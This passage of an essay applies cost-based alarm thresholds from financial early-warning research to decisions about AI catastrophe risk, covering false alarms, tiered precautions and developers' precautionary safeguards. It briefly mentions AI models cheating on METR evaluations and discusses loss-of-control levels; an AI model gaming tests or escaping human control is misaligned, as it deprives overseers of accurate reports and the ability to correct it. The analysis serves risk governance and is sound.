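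Peter Sarlin proposed a measure in 2013 that takes this into account. A source's usefulness is how much following it reduces costs compared with the better of two simple policies, always acting and never acting. Its relative usefulness is that reduction as a share of the simple policy's cost. When a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the better simple policy in the example above is always acting, which costs 95 units. Following A costs 38.5 units, a relative usefulness of 59%, and following B costs 44.75, or 53%. When a miss costs only five times as much, B's relative usefulness is 41% and A's is −24%, so a team would do better to ignore A.

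Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that small changes in the stated preferences can change the results and that the measure is hard to use for policy. They have a point. In Sarlin's measure, policymakers state what share of the total weight a miss should get. Raising that share from 90% to 95% raises the error-cost ratio from 9 to 19, which is enough to make A the better source instead of B. But a simpler formula only hides this sensitivity. Asking policymakers how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed crisis would help, since most people can answer that more reliably than they can choose between 90% and 95%.

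Economists usually chose their alarm thresholds by finding which one would have worked best in the past. Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue for setting the threshold from costs alone, before looking at the data, and they derive the same rule as above. They tested both approaches on a model covering 28 countries, which they estimated from data up to early 2005 and applied to the two years before the global financial crisis. For policymakers who gave at least 70% of the weight to misses, setting the threshold from costs raised relative usefulness by about 3 percentage points on average, and building the costs into the model itself raised it by about 10.

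The fitted thresholds were also unstable. For a policymaker who thought a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio alone gave a threshold of 20%, while the fitted threshold ranged from about 13% to 28% as new data came in. A government could therefore have received an alarm about a country where nothing had changed.

In simulations, the thresholds set from the costs of errors did better in only slightly more than half of the runs, and most differences were not statistically significant. For policymakers who minded false alarms more than misses, the crisis model was mostly worse than using no model, whichever way they set the threshold. Sarlin and von Schweinitz also warn that a threshold based on costs depends on the model giving accurate probabilities, and that different crises probably have somewhat different causes.

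A threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be doesn't need past cases, so it is the only one of these approaches that can be used for AI catastrophes. But economists have had mixed results even though they can check whether their probabilities are calibrated, which forecasters of AI catastrophes can't do.

### Huge stakes, lost trust and harmful precautions

Even when the possible loss is human extinction, whether an alarm justifies a measure depends partly on how much the measure would help. Some people argue that any alarm justifies any measure in this case, and the threshold does approach zero as L grows. But L is the loss that the measure would prevent, which may be very small. Suppose a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as a delay. If the delay would certainly prevent the disaster, the threshold is 0.01%. If the delay has only a 1% chance of preventing it, the threshold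 is 1%.

Some precautions could also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, a delay by a careful developer might let a careless one take the lead. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points in one way and raised it by 0.2 points in another, it would be a bad idea however terrible extinction is, because the loss is the same on both sides and only the probabilities differ.

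Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition that rejects this kind of weighing for the worst risks. It treats them as intolerable and prohibits them outright, and is based partly on the bans on chemical and biological weapons. A fixed ban has the advantage of being harder for an interested party to argue away than an estimate of costs. But someone still has to decide how much evidence shows that a developer has violated the ban, and they could find a violation where there is none or miss a real one.

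Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding. Suppose people respond to only half of A's alarms, because six out of seven are false, but to 90% of B's. Over 100 cases, people who use A fail to act on 2.75 real events, compared with 2.3 for those who use B, and they also have more false alarms. B is therefore better than A however harmful a miss is. The response rates are invented, but the example shows how a very sensitive source can lose its only advantage if people don't trust it.

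Clear definitions can prevent some of this damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people will "cry wolf" over events that fall short of it and make the idea seem speculative. They suggest three degrees: deviations that are easy to contain, serious losses of control that can be contained at great cost, and permanent ones that end in extinction. A warning about the first kind would then not count as a false alarm about the third. Giving probabilities also helps, because if nothing happens, a source that gave a 14% chance hasn't been wrong in the way that a source that only warned of "danger" has.

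Early action can do harm even when it doesn't raise the risk of the catastrophe. For example, withholding a model that is good at finding security flaws also keeps it from people who would fix those flaws. C should include harms like this as well as the developer's lost sales, or it will be too low. Some of these harms also reduce L, because they would still occur if the danger turned out to be real.

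### Whose costs count

A developer and the public can agree on the probability of danger and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $1 billion and its customers another $4 billion. If the company doesn't delay and the danger is real, the net loss is $100 billion, of which the company would bear only $5 billion. Delaying is worthwhile for the company only if the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. Counting everyone's costs, the threshold is 5/(5 + 100), or about 5%. After an alarm from source A, which means a 14% chance of danger, the company would release the model even though a delay would be better overall.

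This problem is different from bias in the company's forecasts, because its staff could be honest and well calibrated and still choose too little caution. Rules that make the company pay for more of the harm could fix the problem, but outside forecasters wouldn't.

Philosophers have argued about whether value judgments belong in science. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave decisions to others.

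Jeffrey's division of labour suits AI forecasting well, but it can't be complete. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also make choices with moral consequences earlier, when they describe their evidence. In one of her examples, a study of dioxin in rats, pathologists looking at the same slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling borderline cases tumours makes people less likely to overlook a danger but more likely to see one that isn't there.

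AI testers also have to decide how to count borderline cases. METR estimated one model's time horizon at 11 hours under one way of counting cheating and at more than 270 hours under another. Testers can reduce the influence of their own values by reporting the result under each reasonable way of counting, as METR did, so that people for whom different errors would be worse can choose which result to use.

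### Cheap steps for weak signals

Most teams can choose among several measures, each with its own threshold. Treating the choice as one between acting and doing nothing, as above, exaggerates the conflict between misses and false alarms. The costs below are invented.

| Step | Cost if there is no danger | Further net loss it would prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model weekly and log more of its actions | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
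| Limit risky abilities to approved users | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Withdraw the model | 30 | 70 | 30% |

An alarm from source A, at 14%, justifies the first two steps but not the third, while an alarm from source B, at 39%, justifies all three. Two people who disagree about whether A's alarms are "good enough" may both be right, because the alarms are good enough to justify extra testing but not withdrawing a model.

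A team can also use the sources in sequence, taking the first two steps whenever A gives an alarm and consulting B before deciding whether to take the third, withdrawing the model. If the sources' errors are unrelated, A gives an alarm in 33 of 100 cases and B confirms about four of those alarms, two-thirds of which are real. The team would then withdraw a model in only about four of 100 cases, but in nearly half of the five real events it would not go beyond the first two steps.

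Reversible steps are especially useful because a mistake does less damage when the team can correct it. A one-month restriction that ends if the next test finds nothing is far less of a burden than a permanent one. This works only if the next test happens before the harm and people actually lift the restriction. If a temporary measure never ends, the team should judge it as a permanent one.

The danger can also become irreversible. Ritika Verma, who helped create the Institute for Security and Technology's scale for loss of control, explains in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that reversibility separates level 3 from level 4. At level 3 people can still correct the problem, and at level 4 they may be losing that ability. A team that waits for the strong evidence available at level 4 may find that its measures no longer work. It therefore makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a costly step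 if the chance to take it is about to disappear.

### Models treated as dangerous "as a precaution"

AI developers have already taken precautions before the evidence was conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, mainly to keep it from helping with biological and similar weapons, although it hadn't determined that the model was capable enough to require them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to a coding model's hacking ability.

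The threshold rule supports this kind of decision. The safeguards cost some money and sometimes blocked legitimate work, but the companies could still release the models. If applying the safeguards unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and wrongly leaving them out does 49, a developer should apply them whenever the chance of danger is above 2%, even if it believes the model is probably safe.

The later laboratory trial with novices doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake, because it was small and its results weren't available when the companies had to decide. A precaution can be right even if the danger turns out not to be real, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

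A company's decision to apply safeguards as a precaution is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. If a company applies safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, outsiders learn only that the company's estimate is at least 10%. For the same reason, the 2025 survey's questions about OpenAI's risk levels partly tested how well people could predict OpenAI's caution.

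The precautions that companies choose may also reflect their own costs. A company can keep selling a model with extra safeguards but not one it withholds, so it has more reason to hesitate before withholding a model than before adding safeguards. Outsiders could judge these decisions better if developers published the probability they had in mind, the threshold they used and the evidence that would make them lift the safeguards.

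The costs of errors are easier to account for if the people who estimate the probability leave them out of their estimates. Suppose the evidence points to a 2% risk, and a manager has set a 5% threshold for acting because a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A worried adviser reports 8% "to be on the safe side", so the manager acts. They have counted the cost of a miss twice, once in the threshold and once in the probability. Readers with different costs can't undo the adviser's adjustment because they don't know how large it was.

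The financial models have a version of this problem. In Sarlin and von Schweinitz's test, the model with the costs of errors built in performed best, but its outputs were no longer probabilities of a crisis. A government with different costs would have to estimate the model again. That is reasonable for a team that makes one kind of decision and can rerun its model, but few people who read an expert's estimate of AI risk can ask the expert to redo it.

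The costs of errors should still influence whom decision-makers consult. A team deciding whether to run cheap extra tests can learn a lot from researchers who notice almost every danger but often raise false alarms. A government considering shutting down a company's largest data centre needs sources that rarely raise false alarms. But a forecaster should give the team and the government the same probability of a catastrophe.
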